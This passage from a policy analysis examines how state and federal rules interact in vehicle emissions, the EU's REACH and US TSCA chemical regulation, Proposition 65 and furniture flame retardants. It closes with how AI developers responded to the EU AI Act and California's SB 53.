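California retained its legal authority and kept its own standards in force, but treated compliance with the federal standards as sufficient.

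### Withdrawal and restoration

In 2018 EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets fuel economy standards, proposed to freeze the standards for model years 2021 to 2026 at the 2020 level. They also proposed to withdraw California's permission to set greenhouse gas limits. California's Air Resources Board answered that it would accept federally compliant cars only if the federal standards were no weaker than its own.

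In June 2019, 17 carmakers, including Ford, General Motors and Toyota, tried to avoid a fight between the federal government and California by asking President Trump for rules that California could support. They told California's governor they wanted a compromise between the existing standards and the proposed ones. In July, Ford, BMW, Volkswagen and Honda agreed with California to cut new-vehicle emissions by 3.7 percent a year from 2022 to 2026, and electric vehicle credits could cover up to one percentage point of that. Volvo joined later.

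EPA withdrew the waiver in September 2019 and gave two reasons. It returned to the 2008 reading of the statute, under which California could get a waiver only if it needed the particular standards at issue. It also relied on NHTSA's finding that a 1975 law preempted California's standards. That law bars states from adopting rules "related to fuel economy standards", and NHTSA argued that a limit on carbon dioxide is in practice a limit on fuel use. Fourteen other states and the District of Columbia had copied California's greenhouse gas standards, and they also lost the power to enforce them, since section 177 lets states copy only standards that have a waiver.

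In April 2020 the two agencies issued weaker federal standards, which tightened by 1.5 percent a year. The next table shows how a starting limit of 100 would fall over five years at each annual rate.

| Path | Emissions allowed after five years |
|---|---|
| Freeze proposed in 2018 | 100 |
| Federal rule of 2020, 1.5 percent a year | 93 |
| Agreement with California, 3.7 percent a year | 83 |
| Federal rule of 2012, 5 percent a year | 77 |

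The new national standards were much weaker than those already adopted, though still slightly stricter than the previous year's. The agreement preserved about three-quarters of the emissions cut that the 2012 rule would have required, but only for five companies. General Motors instead intervened in court to defend the federal position, then withdrew three weeks after the 2020 presidential election.

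The next administration reversed both decisions. EPA standards published in December 2021 tightened by nearly 10 percent for 2023 models and by 5, 6.6 and 10 percent in the following three years, cutting allowed emissions by about 28 percent in total. NHTSA repealed its preemption rule that month, and in March 2022 EPA restored the waiver, returning to its 2009 reading of the statute. A federal appeals court upheld the restoration in 2024, although it dismissed most of the challengers' claims for lack of standing. In 2024 EPA also adopted limits for 2027 to 2032 that aimed at a fleet average of 85 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, and NHTSA set fuel economy standards expected to yield about 50.4 miles per gallon in 2031. Ford and the main carmakers' association asked to join the litigation on EPA's side.

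California had gone much further in 2022, when it adopted Advanced Clean Cars II. The program required 35 percent of new cars sold in 2026 to be zero-emission vehicles or plug-in hybrids, rising to 100 percent in 2035. EPA granted a waiver for it in December 2024. By then, states with about 30 percent of the national market had adopted the program.

Written targets were not quickly producing cleaner cars. *EPA Report* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, interpreted EPA's figures for 2024 models as showing little progress and attributed most of the limited improvement to the stricter federal standards.

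### Congress, the repeal and the courts

The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel an agency's recent rule by a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. It also forbids the agency to issue substantially the same rule again without new legislation. In February 2025 EPA sent Congress three of California's waivers, covering Advanced Clean Cars II, electric truck sales and nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate's parliamentarian both concluded that the waivers were not rules, but the Senate passed resolutions cancelling all three. President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

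In February 2026, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) then withdrew the 2009 finding and repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, and that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger the public. The repeal took effect on April 20 and applied retroactively to vehicles from the 2012 model year onward (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*). A coalition including Massachusetts and California challenged it in March, and the case was still pending on November 19 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

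NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), signed on September 25, keeps fuel economy standards but resets them at a lower level for model years 2022 to 2031, including years whose cars are already on the road. The agency expects an average of 34.9 miles per gallon in 2031, down from the earlier projection of 50.4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). The new figure is close to the 34.1 miles per gallon that the National Program required for 2016. The drop from 50.4 somewhat overstates the change, because under the proposed version of the rule NHTSA stopped counting electric cars when it set the standards.

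Enforcement has also weakened. Automotive Fleet reported in 2025 that the Senate's budget bill would abolish fines for missing the fuel economy standards, and Congress enacted that change in July, so manufacturers are no longer fined for missing the 34.9 mpg target.

California's older greenhouse gas standards are the main limits left, and the federal government is attacking them in court and in Congress. In March 2026 the Justice Department sued the Air Resources Board, again arguing that a carbon dioxide limit is effectively a fuel economy rule. In June EPA sent Congress four more waivers for possible repeal, including the 2009 waiver for California's first greenhouse gas standards and the 2013 waiver for the program that followed. According to DieselNet's *US EPA sends four California waivers to Congress for potential repeal*, EPA argued that waivers have national effect because other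 states can copy the standards under section 177. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why the EPA Is Attacking California's Clean Car Standards (Again)* objected that carmakers had long since fully met the 2009 standards.

EPA's claim about the national effect of California's standards is weak for states that copy them, because those states chose to. The claim is stronger where a company sells the California version of a car in a state that never adopted the standards.

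On September 2, federal judge Beryl Howell issued a preliminary order blocking EPA's June submission to Congress. She accused the agency of telling Congress that the waivers were rules while ignoring the consequences of calling them that. Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, reported that Congress had been preparing to vote in September and that the case over the 2025 resolutions was still pending. Since September 2025, California has let manufacturers follow its older standards while the litigation continues.

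If the federal government wins all of these cases, the rules will be uniform nationwide, but no American jurisdiction will limit greenhouse gases from new cars. Section 209 bans state emission standards for new vehicles in general terms, so EPA can argue that the ban applies even to a pollutant that federal law no longer limits.

Smog limits have fared better so far. The federal standards still apply, although in May 2026 EPA proposed delaying its next set from the 2027 to the 2029 model year. EPA's 2023 rule for heavy trucks requires engines to meet their emission limits for up to 650,000 miles or 11 years, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *GHG Mitigation under the Clean Air Act*. In July 2026 EPA proposed shortening that period, which would weaken the rule without changing the limits.

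### The carmakers' case against two standards

Section 177 prevents a "patchwork" of fifty different state rules, the usual objection to state regulation. But complying with two standards can cost more than producing two designs, because many of the rules apply to the average across the vehicles a company sells in each state.

A company selling the same vehicles under the same fleet-average limit can comply in one state and not in another, because buyers choose different vehicles. Suppose its cars emit 200 grams per mile, its pickups emit 350, and the limit is an average of 250. If two-thirds of its buyers in California choose cars, its average there is 250, which meets the limit. If half of its buyers in Vermont choose pickups, its average there is 275, and it would have to ration pickups or discount cars in that state. California reduced this problem as part of the 2009 settlement by letting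 companies average their sales across all the states that used its rule. Later standards reduced it further by giving larger vehicles looser targets.

Sales quotas for electric cars are harder to defend against this objection because carmakers can engineer every car to meet a tailpipe limit, but meeting a quota also depends on what buyers choose. The 35 percent requirement for 2026 models came when electric cars and plug-in hybrids made up about a tenth of new sales nationally, and many of the states that copied California's rule had fewer chargers and fewer interested buyers than California. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied Congress for relief before the 2025 resolutions. In 2019, several of the same companies had asked for a rule California could accept, so they plausibly objected less to one state setting stricter standards than to what California now demanded.

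In July 2023 the truck makers' association agreed to meet California's targets for zero-emission trucks in return for more time and for nitrogen oxides limits that matched federal ones. In August 2025, after Congress had canceled the waivers that let California enforce its own standards, four manufacturers sued to escape the agreement, and a court temporarily barred California from enforcing it. Companies may keep voluntary commitments to a strict state only while the state could otherwise compel them to comply.

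Carmakers also reasonably argue that they need stable rules to plan new models. Franckx notes that their planning cycle in the 1970s ran from five to seven years. Regulators set the federal greenhouse gas limit for 2025 models in 2012, weakened it in 2020, strengthened it in 2021 and abolished it in 2026. Companies cannot reliably design cars for a limit that changes this often. The changes were all federal, however, so a single federal rule would not have prevented them.

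Arguments about the cost of emission standards rest on limited evidence, and manufacturers treat their compliance costs as confidential. Bresnahan and Yao, whose work Franckx surveys, estimated that in the first years after 1970 the loss in car performance was as large as the extra manufacturing cost and the wasted fuel combined. From 1973, technical progress mostly offset the tightening limits. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, in a study requested by California's regulator, concluded that emission rules accounted for only a modest part of the rise in car prices and had little visible effect on the industry's performance.

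The Transportation Department says its 2026 fuel economy rule will cut the average cost of a new vehicle by $1,300 (Roll Call, *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks*, 2026). A car driven 12,000 miles a year uses about 344 gallons at 34.9 miles per gallon and 238 at 50.4. At $3 a gallon, the extra fuel would cost about $320 a year and cancel the saving in roughly four years. This estimate is rough because test results overstate real mileage and electric cars account for part of the gap between the two averages. Buyers who keep a car briefly may still prefer the cheaper one.

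### Why one rule rose in 2009 and fell later

In both 2009 and 2019, federal officials sought a single national rule that would let carmakers sell one fleet in every state. NHTSA and EPA named the 2019 rule "One National Program". The 2009 program made the national standard stricter, but the later one loosened it.

Much of the difference lies in what California could do if it rejected a national standard. In 2009 it had just received its waiver, and more than a dozen states were ready to enforce its limits. A national rule much weaker than California's would have left carmakers facing two standards, so the agreement had to be strict enough for California to accept. In 2019 EPA withdrew the waiver before setting the new level, and California could only hope to win in court. That possibility still helped persuade five companies to accept standards that tightened by 3.7 percent a year when federal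 law required 1.5 percent.

California held a waiver both throughout 2018, when the federal government proposed the freeze, and in 2024, when EPA adopted the strictest limits in its history. The administration's preferences determined the direction of federal policy each time, and California's authority mainly affected how much protection survived when federal standards were weakened. The circumstances of 2009 were also unusual. The Supreme Court had just forced EPA to take up greenhouse gases, and the federal government was rescuing General Motors and Chrysler from bankruptcy, which left both companies in a poor position to resist.

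A weakness in section 209 made the reversals easier. California needs a federal waiver for every standard, and the waiver depends on whether the state needs "such State standards". EPA read those words one way in 2008 and 2019 and the other way in 2009 and 2022, as the party in the White House changed. EPA would not have had that choice under an ordinary federal floor, because a state could exceed the floor without asking. Congress's cancellation is more durable than EPA's reversals because a later administration cannot simply grant an equivalent waiver.

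The EU's car exhaust limits kept getting stricter without a strict state to push them, and they are harder to reverse than American greenhouse gas limits. The EU set its limits through legislation that needed broad agreement among governments. The American limits rested on an agency's finding, which a new administration could undo with just a new rule.

### Mutual recognition of American and European cars

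In an August 2025 joint statement on trade, the United States and the EU proposed a different kind of uniformity, saying they intended to "accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for automobiles. A car built to American rules could then be sold unchanged in Europe, and vice versa. The two sides did not say whether the arrangement covered emission limits as well as safety rules, and the statement changed no law by itself.

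Road safety groups object mainly on behalf of people outside the car. EU rules test how a car's front strikes a pedestrian's head and legs, and American rules have no equivalent. Since 2024 the EU has also required new cars to have automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping and a system that warns drivers who exceed the speed limit. The United States has also decided to require automatic braking, but manufacturers have until 2029 to comply. European authorities approve a model before it goes on sale, whereas American manufacturers certify their own cars and face recalls if the cars don't meet the standards.

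Defenders of mutual recognition reply that American rules are stricter in other respects. They include tests of how well a car protects people who are not wearing seat belts, and they require a roof that resists crushing in a rollover. These defenders argue that the two systems offer similar protection by different means, and that duplicate testing adds cost for little benefit. The reply is reasonable for the people inside the car, but it does not answer the objection about pedestrians, who do not choose the cars that endanger them.

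Mutual recognition could also weaken protection on both sides. A model that a company now sells unchanged on both continents has to pass the European pedestrian tests and the American roof test. If either approval opened both markets, the company could drop whichever test its home government does not require. The written rules would be as strict as before in both places, but the car could be less safe in each. Holzinger and Knill expect this downward pressure from strict mutual recognition.

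California's 2009 promise to accept federally compliant cars was also a form of recognition, but only in one direction. When the federal government moved to weaken its standards in 2018, California made its acceptance depend on the federal standards being at least as strict as its own, a condition the trade statement did not contain.

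## Chemical regulation in Europe and the United States

Chemical laws cover tens of thousands of substances, most of whose dangers are poorly understood, whereas car rules cover one kind of product and a few dozen companies. The EU passed a single law that gradually restricts more substances and mostly stops member countries from setting stricter rules for those it has restricted. The United States had a weak national law for forty years, and states increasingly passed their own bans. In 2016 Congress strengthened the national law and also limited how strict state rules can be, with the limits taking effect one chemical at a time.

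### How REACH works

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law since 2007, stands for registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it by sending the European Chemicals Agency data on its hazards and uses. A company that fails to register may not sell the substance. The required tests become more extensive at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. During evaluation, the agency checks some of the registration files, and national authorities examine substances that worry them. Either review can lead to an order for more tests.

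Authorisation applies to substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer or build up in the body. Once the EU has put a substance on the authorisation list and a set date has passed, companies may use it only with permission for that particular use. A restriction instead bans or limits a substance directly, for example in toys.

Authorisation works like a process standard because it binds factories in the EU but not those abroad. An importer can therefore sell a finished article containing a substance that EU factories need permission to use. A restriction can close that gap because it also applies to imported goods.

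Article 114 of the EU treaty, which lets the EU harmonize national laws for the single market, requires the European Commission to base its proposals on health, safety and the environment on "a high level of protection" and to take account of new scientific facts. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German complaint about a directive on bank deposit guarantees, holding that the EU did not have to match the strictest protection found in any one member country. The duty therefore weighs against adopting the weakest national standard, but it allows a common rule that is weaker than some of the national rules it replaces.

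A country that wants to keep a stricter rule after harmonization must justify it to the Commission. To introduce a new stricter rule, it needs new scientific evidence and a problem specific to that country that arose after the EU acted. Few requests can meet both conditions. Denmark has repeatedly won approval to keep lower limits on nitrites in meat, but Germany failed to keep its own limits on arsenic, antimony and mercury in toys.

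Countries have more freedom where the EU has not set a limit. PFAS are a large family of chemicals that repel water and grease and barely break down in the environment. France banned cosmetics and most clothing containing them from January 2026, while the EU was still considering a broad restriction that Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway had proposed in 2023. A REACH restriction largely prevents countries from setting stricter limits of their own, but a strict government can seek a tighter rule for the whole EU instead of an exception for itself.

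### The abandoned revision

The Commission announced a broad revision of REACH in 2020 and then postponed it several times. According to the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, the revision was supposed to improve companies' registration files, identify dangerous substances more reliably, simplify authorisation and restriction, and make more imports comply. The Commission's review board rejected a first version in September 2025. On April 27, 2026, Commissioner Roswall told members of the European Parliament that no proposal would follow, as reported in National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). She argued that companies needed legal certainty.

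The Commission plans to simplify REACH through committees that help it apply EU laws, and to enforce the rules better at the border. Germany's chemical industry association welcomed the decision and said REACH was already among the strictest chemical laws in the world, according to SCI's *EU REACH regulation*. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry, against 14 with civil society, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*. The count does not show whether the meetings changed the decision.

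Abandoning the revision didn't loosen any existing limit, and new restrictions are still possible. By July 2026, the Commission had adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and had 6 more in the final stages of evaluation, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026). The weak registration files remain a problem, because regulators need good data to justify a restriction.

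### REACH outside Europe

Bradford treats REACH as an example of the Brussels effect, but companies can confine some parts of the law to Europe more easily than others. A company pays for registration tests once and files the results with the European Chemicals Agency, without changing the products it sells in the United States. Registration affects other countries mainly because the agency publishes much of the data, which foreign regulators and customers can use. Restrictions are more likely to change goods sold elsewhere. A toymaker that has to remove a plastic softener for Europe may remove it from all its toys to avoid running two supply chains. A producer of bulk chemicals can more easily stop selling a solvent in Europe and keep selling it in other markets.

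Many large manufacturers give suppliers worldwide a list of banned or restricted substances that draws on the EU's list of substances of very high concern. These lists are good evidence that REACH influences purchasing, but weaker evidence that companies reformulate their products, since the lists don't show how much of a chemical has disappeared from goods outside Europe. The evidence consists mostly of such lists and companies' own accounts, and is much less precise than the comparison of car models after Japan's subsidy.

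In 2013 South Korea passed a law modelled on the EU's REACH regulation. The law, commonly called K-REACH, imposes similar duties to register and evaluate chemicals. At first, companies had to register substances already on the market only if they were on a government list of about 500, whereas REACH covered nearly all such substances above one tonne a year. Korea extended the duty to the remaining existing substances in 2018, with deadlines running to 2030. In 2025 it raised the threshold for registering new substances from 100 kilograms a year to one tonne, the EU's level.

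Korea's law drew on an EU model, but much of the political pressure for it came from a disaster at home. In 2011 investigators linked deaths from lung disease to disinfectants that people had added to their humidifiers, and the scandal built support for stricter control.

China's 2010 rules, often called "China REACH," covered only new substances, not the thousands already in use. Britain copied almost all of REACH when it left the EU, but has since adopted far fewer restrictions than the EU. Both countries adopted REACH's procedures more fully than its strictness, which fits Holzinger and colleagues' finding that governments in contact with each other copy the idea of a rule more readily than its numerical limits.

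### The 1976 act and the turn to Congress

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) gave EPA power to regulate industrial chemicals but made it hard to use. About 62,000 substances already in use stayed on the market without a review. To restrict one, EPA had to show that its rule was the least burdensome way to provide adequate protection, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of its asbestos ban for failing that test. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption in Proposed Amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2015) reported that EPA had issued very few rules restricting chemicals in four decades.

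The 1976 act could displace state rules mainly after EPA had acted, so in practice states had wide freedom. In the 2000s they began to ban particular flame retardants and the use of bisphenol A (BPA), a plastics ingredient, in baby bottles. Sheaffer (2017), in *TSCA Reform, Preemption, and Manufacturer Influence*, links the drive for reform to the growth of state and foreign rules, and argues that this growth made preemption a key issue. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, published principles for a modernized federal law in 2009. The theory of defensive preemption predicts this sequence, in which industry turns to Congress once states have become active.

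The House passed its first bill by 398 votes to 1 in 2015 and the final version by 403 to 12 in 2016, and the Senate approved the final version by voice vote. The law was a compromise. EPA must now review existing chemicals by set deadlines, judge whether a chemical is dangerous without considering cost, and reach a safety finding before a new chemical goes on sale. In return, EPA decisions override more state rules.

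### How a federal decision displaces state rules

Preemption under the 2016 law depends on how far EPA has got with a chemical. The table follows a chemical that EPA has designated high priority, using the rules in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code. It leaves out waivers and the older state laws that are exempt.

| Stage | Can a state adopt a new restriction? | Can it enforce one it adopted earlier? |
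|---|---|---|
| EPA has not yet defined the scope of its review | Yes | Yes |
| EPA is reviewing the chemical | No | Yes |
| EPA has found an unreasonable risk, but its rule is not yet in effect | Yes | Yes |
| EPA's rule is in effect | No | No |
| EPA has found no unreasonable risk | No | No |

The second row is the "pause," which starts when EPA defines the scope of the review. EPA should do this within six months of designating the chemical. The pause ends when EPA publishes the result or its deadline passes, whichever comes first. The deadline is three and a half years after the review begins, according to Bloomberg Law's *Practitioner Insights*, so the pause lasts about three years if EPA publishes the scope on time. If EPA misses the deadline, states regain their freedom to regulate the chemical before EPA publishes the result.

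A final EPA rule, or an EPA finding that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, also stops states from enforcing restrictions they already have, even stricter ones. But this applies only to the hazards, exposures and uses covered by EPA's final action. If EPA regulates a solvent in dry cleaning and degreasing, a state may still ban it in hobby glue, as long as EPA did not consider that use.

States can keep enforcing restrictions on specific chemicals that they adopted before April 22, 2016, and can keep acting under any state law that was in effect on August 31, 2003. EPA's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* interprets the second exemption as covering future regulations issued under those older laws. A state with a broad statute from the 1990s can therefore keep adding restrictions, whereas a state that passed the same statute in 2017 can't.

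States may also require companies to report or monitor chemicals in ways that no federal law requires, and the act does not block lawsuits by injured people. Most state laws on air, water and waste remain in force unless they restrict a chemical in a way that conflicts with EPA's decision.

States can also ask for waivers. EPA must grant a waiver from the pause if, for example, the state has a concern based on peer-reviewed science and its rule would neither unduly burden interstate commerce nor violate federal law. If EPA doesn't answer within 110 days, the waiver takes effect automatically. A waiver from a final decision is harder to get because EPA may refuse it even when the state shows compelling conditions. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, EPA must approve California's car standards unless it finds a specific defect.

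### What federal review has produced

Federal review has been slow. EPA chose the first ten chemicals in 2016. By mid-2026 it had issued final rules for five of them, asbestos and four solvents (Beveridge & Diamond, *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, 2026), and all five faced court challenges. Three others had only proposed rules, and two had none. EPA has two years after finding an unreasonable risk to issue a final rule. It made that finding for the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020, and in 2026 it expected to issue a rule that August.

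A court-approved settlement required EPA to finish eleven more reviews in 2026. It had completed one by the middle of the year, and the other ten were due by December 31. EPA's funding was also uncertain, because Congress extended its authority to charge companies fees only until December 11 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*).

EPA's delays have left states freer to regulate chemicals than industry expected. Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reported in May that states could regulate more than a dozen chemicals because EPA had missed a deadline, but few had done so. Many legislatures probably lack the staff to assess industrial solvents, and the threat of later federal preemption gives them less reason to try.

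Tying preemption to a federal decision protects states when the agency does nothing, unlike a blanket ban on state rules. It protects them less when the agency acts weakly, because a lenient final rule displaces state law as completely as a strict one. If EPA later weakened a rule, the maximum protection states could require would also fall.

### State PFAS laws

By October 2025 at least 20 states had banned PFAS from some products, such as cookware, cosmetics, food packaging and firefighting foam, according to Bloomberg Law's *Industries Answer Trump’s Call for State PFAS Laws Causing Harm* (2025). Minnesota adopted the broadest rules in 2023. It banned PFAS in several product categories from 2025, and in all others from 2032 unless the use is necessary, according to Valenzuela (2023) of Safer States, a network that campaigns for such laws. Washington will restrict PFAS in clothing from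 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Navigating New PFAS and Chemical Rules in 2026*.

In August 2025 the Trump administration asked businesses which state laws were harming the economy, and received more than 200 responses. Trade groups complained most about the laws in Minnesota, Maine and New Mexico that cover all products. Kathrin Belliveau of the Toy Association told Bloomberg Law that companies can't make a different design for each state, because a company selling through Amazon can't control where its toys end up. If she is right, one state's ban can change toys across the country, which would explain why state bans appeal to campaigners and why industry is urgently requesting a federal rule.

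Companies also object to the breadth of the bans. Many states define PFAS so widely that the term covers more than 350,000 compounds, of which only about 800 are in commercial use. Regulating the whole group prevents companies from replacing a banned compound with a similar one, but it also covers substances that may be much less dangerous. Kevin Fay, who represents producers and users of PFAS, asked for a single federal reporting system that would identify the riskiest compounds.

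A semiconductor trade group recognized that there is little federal action to preempt state PFAS bans, because EPA has not broadly restricted PFAS in products. To displace those bans, industry needs either new EPA rules or a change in the statute. A bill before Congress in 2026 would set national limits, phasing out nonessential uses and prohibiting detectable releases within ten years, according to Arnold & Porter's *Congress Considers Broad PFAS Legislation* (2026). Finishing and Coating's *Congress Considers Broad PFAS Legislation Targeting Nonessential Uses and Environmental Releases* notes that the bill does not expressly preempt stricter state limits, so it would probably set a minimum that states could exceed.

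### Proposals that would widen preemption

The House draft of January 2026 would leave TSCA's preemption clause unchanged but alter the federal decisions that trigger it. According to the committee staff's summary, *Chemicals in Commerce* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2026), EPA would consider only uses that are intended, known or more likely than not to occur. It could not simply assume that companies break other laws, such as those on worker safety, and it would have to choose cost-effective restrictions.

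*How a new House bill could gut state protections from harmful chemicals* (2026), from the campaign group EWG, argues that under the bill EPA would find more chemicals safe and so displace more state bans. Its best example is formaldehyde. EPA found in its last review that it posed an unreasonable risk, but in December 2025 the agency changed its method and nearly doubled the amount it considers safe to inhale. A lenient rule based on the new figure could displace New York's ban on formaldehyde in children's products.

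The argument is weaker for uses that EPA would leave out of its reviews. Preemption extends only to what EPA's final action covers, so narrower reviews would leave more uses open to state regulation. The draft would threaten state rules mainly where EPA and the state regulate the same use and EPA finds less danger in it than the state does.

Business groups have concentrated on federal standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Reforms to TSCA* (2026) supported a requirement to reduce unreasonable risks only as far as "reasonably feasible", and did not ask Congress to change the preemption clause. Companies may not need to change the clause if weaker federal decisions would have the same effect on state law.

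Congress put off the amendments before the November elections. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress was unlikely to pass more than a fee renewal, and Democrats will control both chambers of the next one. Separately, Safer States' *State authority under threat* reports that Congress is considering whether to remove states' power over chemicals in food and its packaging, and that nearly 350 state legislators have asked it to preserve state authority over chemicals.

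### Warnings under Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, mostly requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The list has about 1,000 entries, according to *Assessing Dietary Consumption of Toxicant-Laden Foods and Beverages by Age and Ethnicity*. Private citizens can sue violators and keep a quarter of the penalties. The business has to prove that the exposure was too low to need a warning.

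A company can avoid the warning by removing the chemical. Suppose it sells 100,000 units in California and 900,000 elsewhere, and removing the chemical costs 10 cents a unit. Reformulating every unit costs $100,000. Reformulating only the California units costs $10,000, plus $150,000 for a second production line. If the warning would drive away 3 percent of Californian buyers, each worth $40 in profit, keeping the chemical would cost the company $120,000, so reformulating everywhere is cheapest. If the warning would drive away only 1 percent, the company would lose $40,000 and will keep the chemical.

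In a study published in 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Silent Spring Institute interviewed people at 32 large manufacturers and retailers. About three-quarters said California's Proposition 65 had led their companies to reformulate products, and about two-thirds said it also encouraged reformulation outside the state. These findings come from executives' accounts rather than measurements of products, and companies that have reformulated may be more willing to talk.

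The same group had earlier studied blood and urine samples from a national health survey. Levels of most of the chemicals they could track fell after California listed them, both in the state and in the rest of the country. After the state listed BPA, levels in people's bodies fell by roughly 15 percent, but levels of BPS, a related chemical that was not listed, rose by roughly 20 percent, apparently because companies had replaced BPA with BPS.

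The samples cannot show how much of the decline the law caused. If companies reformulated nationally because of the law, levels would fall equally inside and outside California, and comparing the two would make an effective law look useless. Levels would also fall equally if the law had done nothing and companies were responding to federal rules or bad publicity. The interviews support the first explanation for some products, but do not show how much of the decline it accounts for.

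Critics of Proposition 65 usually complain that it produces too many warnings. Because a sign costs much less than a lawsuit, a cautious business may post a warning without testing anything. Californians see warnings in parking garages and hotels, with little indication of how large the risk is. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn about acrylamide, which forms when beans roast, and the state exempted coffee the next year.

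This complaint is compatible with the evidence of reformulation, but the law could become less effective if shoppers see warnings everywhere. One more warning would then deter fewer of them, and the company in the example would have less reason to remove the chemical. The threat of lawsuits and retailers' refusal to stock labeled goods can preserve some of the pressure.

### Flame retardants in furniture

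California also spread a fire-safety rule that created a chemical hazard. From 1975, its Technical Bulletin 117 required furniture foam to withstand a small open flame for at least 12 seconds, and manufacturers met the test by adding flame retardants. *Factors for Consideration in an Open-Flame Test for Assessing Fire Blocking Performance* describes how the practice became common across the country because California's market was so large. From 1970 to 2004, the United States and Canada used about 46,000 tonnes of one flame-retardant mixture, pentaBDE, mainly in furniture. *Hand-Me-Down Hazard* reports that pentaBDE made up about 4 percent of the weight of foam from one old couch.

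These chemicals don't bind to the foam, so they escape into house dust. *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children* reports that levels of the components of pentaBDE in dust were 7 to 10 times higher in California than in other parts of the United States and Canada. *Environmental Chemicals in Pregnant Women in the United States* reports that levels of PBDEs, the chemical group that includes pentaBDE, were around twice as high in Californians as in other Americans.

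Those gaps also show that the rule only partly affected furniture sold outside California. If every manufacturer had sold its California furniture nationwide, dust should have contained similar amounts of the chemicals everywhere. Many manufacturers probably used untreated foam where they could. But people in other states still had the chemicals in their homes because of a test their own governments had never adopted.

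The test may not have prevented many fires either. Researchers questioned whether the amounts of flame retardant in furniture did much to slow a fire, and the *Chicago Tribune* publicized those doubts and the health concerns in 2012. American industry had stopped making pentaBDE in 2004, but the test stayed in force, so manufacturers switched to chlorinated and then organophosphorus retardants. Some organophosphorus retardants affect hormones and child development, according to *Chemical exposures from upholstered furniture with various flame retardant technologies*. Banning single chemicals could not solve the problem while the test still gave companies a reason to add flame retardants.

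In 2013, California replaced its open-flame test for furniture materials with a smoldering-cigarette test that manufacturers can pass without flame retardants. *Pruning chemicals from the green building landscape* reports that studies of people's exposure contributed to the change, and that Massachusetts and Boston then revised their fire codes. *Reconciling chemical flame retardant exposure and fire risk in domestic furniture* reports that Britain kept the strict ignition rule it adopted in 1988, after fire deaths had doubled in twenty years, and that its house dust has some of the world's highest concentrations of flame retardants.

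In December 2020 Congress made California's revised flammability test the national standard. The law bars states from setting different fire rules for home furniture but lets them regulate health risks from the chemicals in it. Several states ban flame retardants in furniture.

California's 2013 revision was less strict about open flames but more protective against toxic chemicals, so it cannot be ranked on a single scale of strictness. This is a problem for national minimum standards as well as maximum ones. If Congress had made the 1975 test a national minimum, California could have added requirements but could not have dropped the open-flame test. It would have needed Congress to correct a mistake that it was able to correct on its own.

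## How AI developers have responded to European and Californian rules

The European Union and California were among the first governments to require developers of the most advanced AI models to manage catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. Many of the strictest apply to uses the Act calls high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Separate requirements for general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. Companies that offer these models in the EU must generally document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies with the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

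California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework (a written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks) and to report safety incidents to the state.

Most AI developers subject to the European and Californian rules sell the same models worldwide. If one strict jurisdiction sets their practice everywhere, they should have changed their conduct elsewhere when these rules arrived, beyond what they were already doing. Some duties are much easier than others to confine to one jurisdiction.

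| Duty | In the EU | In California | Can a company confine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Signatories of the EU code give it to the AI Office | Publish it | Yes in the EU, no in California |
| Evaluation of a new model | Carry it out and report to the AI Office | Publish a summary of the risk assessment | Hardly, because one model serves every market |
| Incident report | Send it to the AI Office | Send it to the state's emergency office | Yes |
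| Training data | Publish a summary on the EU's template | Publish a short statement, under a separate law | Not the published text |

### The forecast of 2022

Three months before ChatGPT's release, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the proposed AI Act would change products outside Europe. They built on Bradford's conditions and examined the cost of making a second version of an AI system. That cost depends heavily on whether the two versions have to diverge early in development, which they called "early forking".

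Suppose an EU-compliant model would earn a company $50 million less outside Europe than an unrestricted version, because customers there dislike the restrictions. If the rule concerns training data, offering both versions requires a second training run, and if that costs $300 million, the company does better to sell the compliant model everywhere. If the rule only requires a filter on the model's answers, a separate European version might cost $2 million, so the company applies the filter only in Europe.

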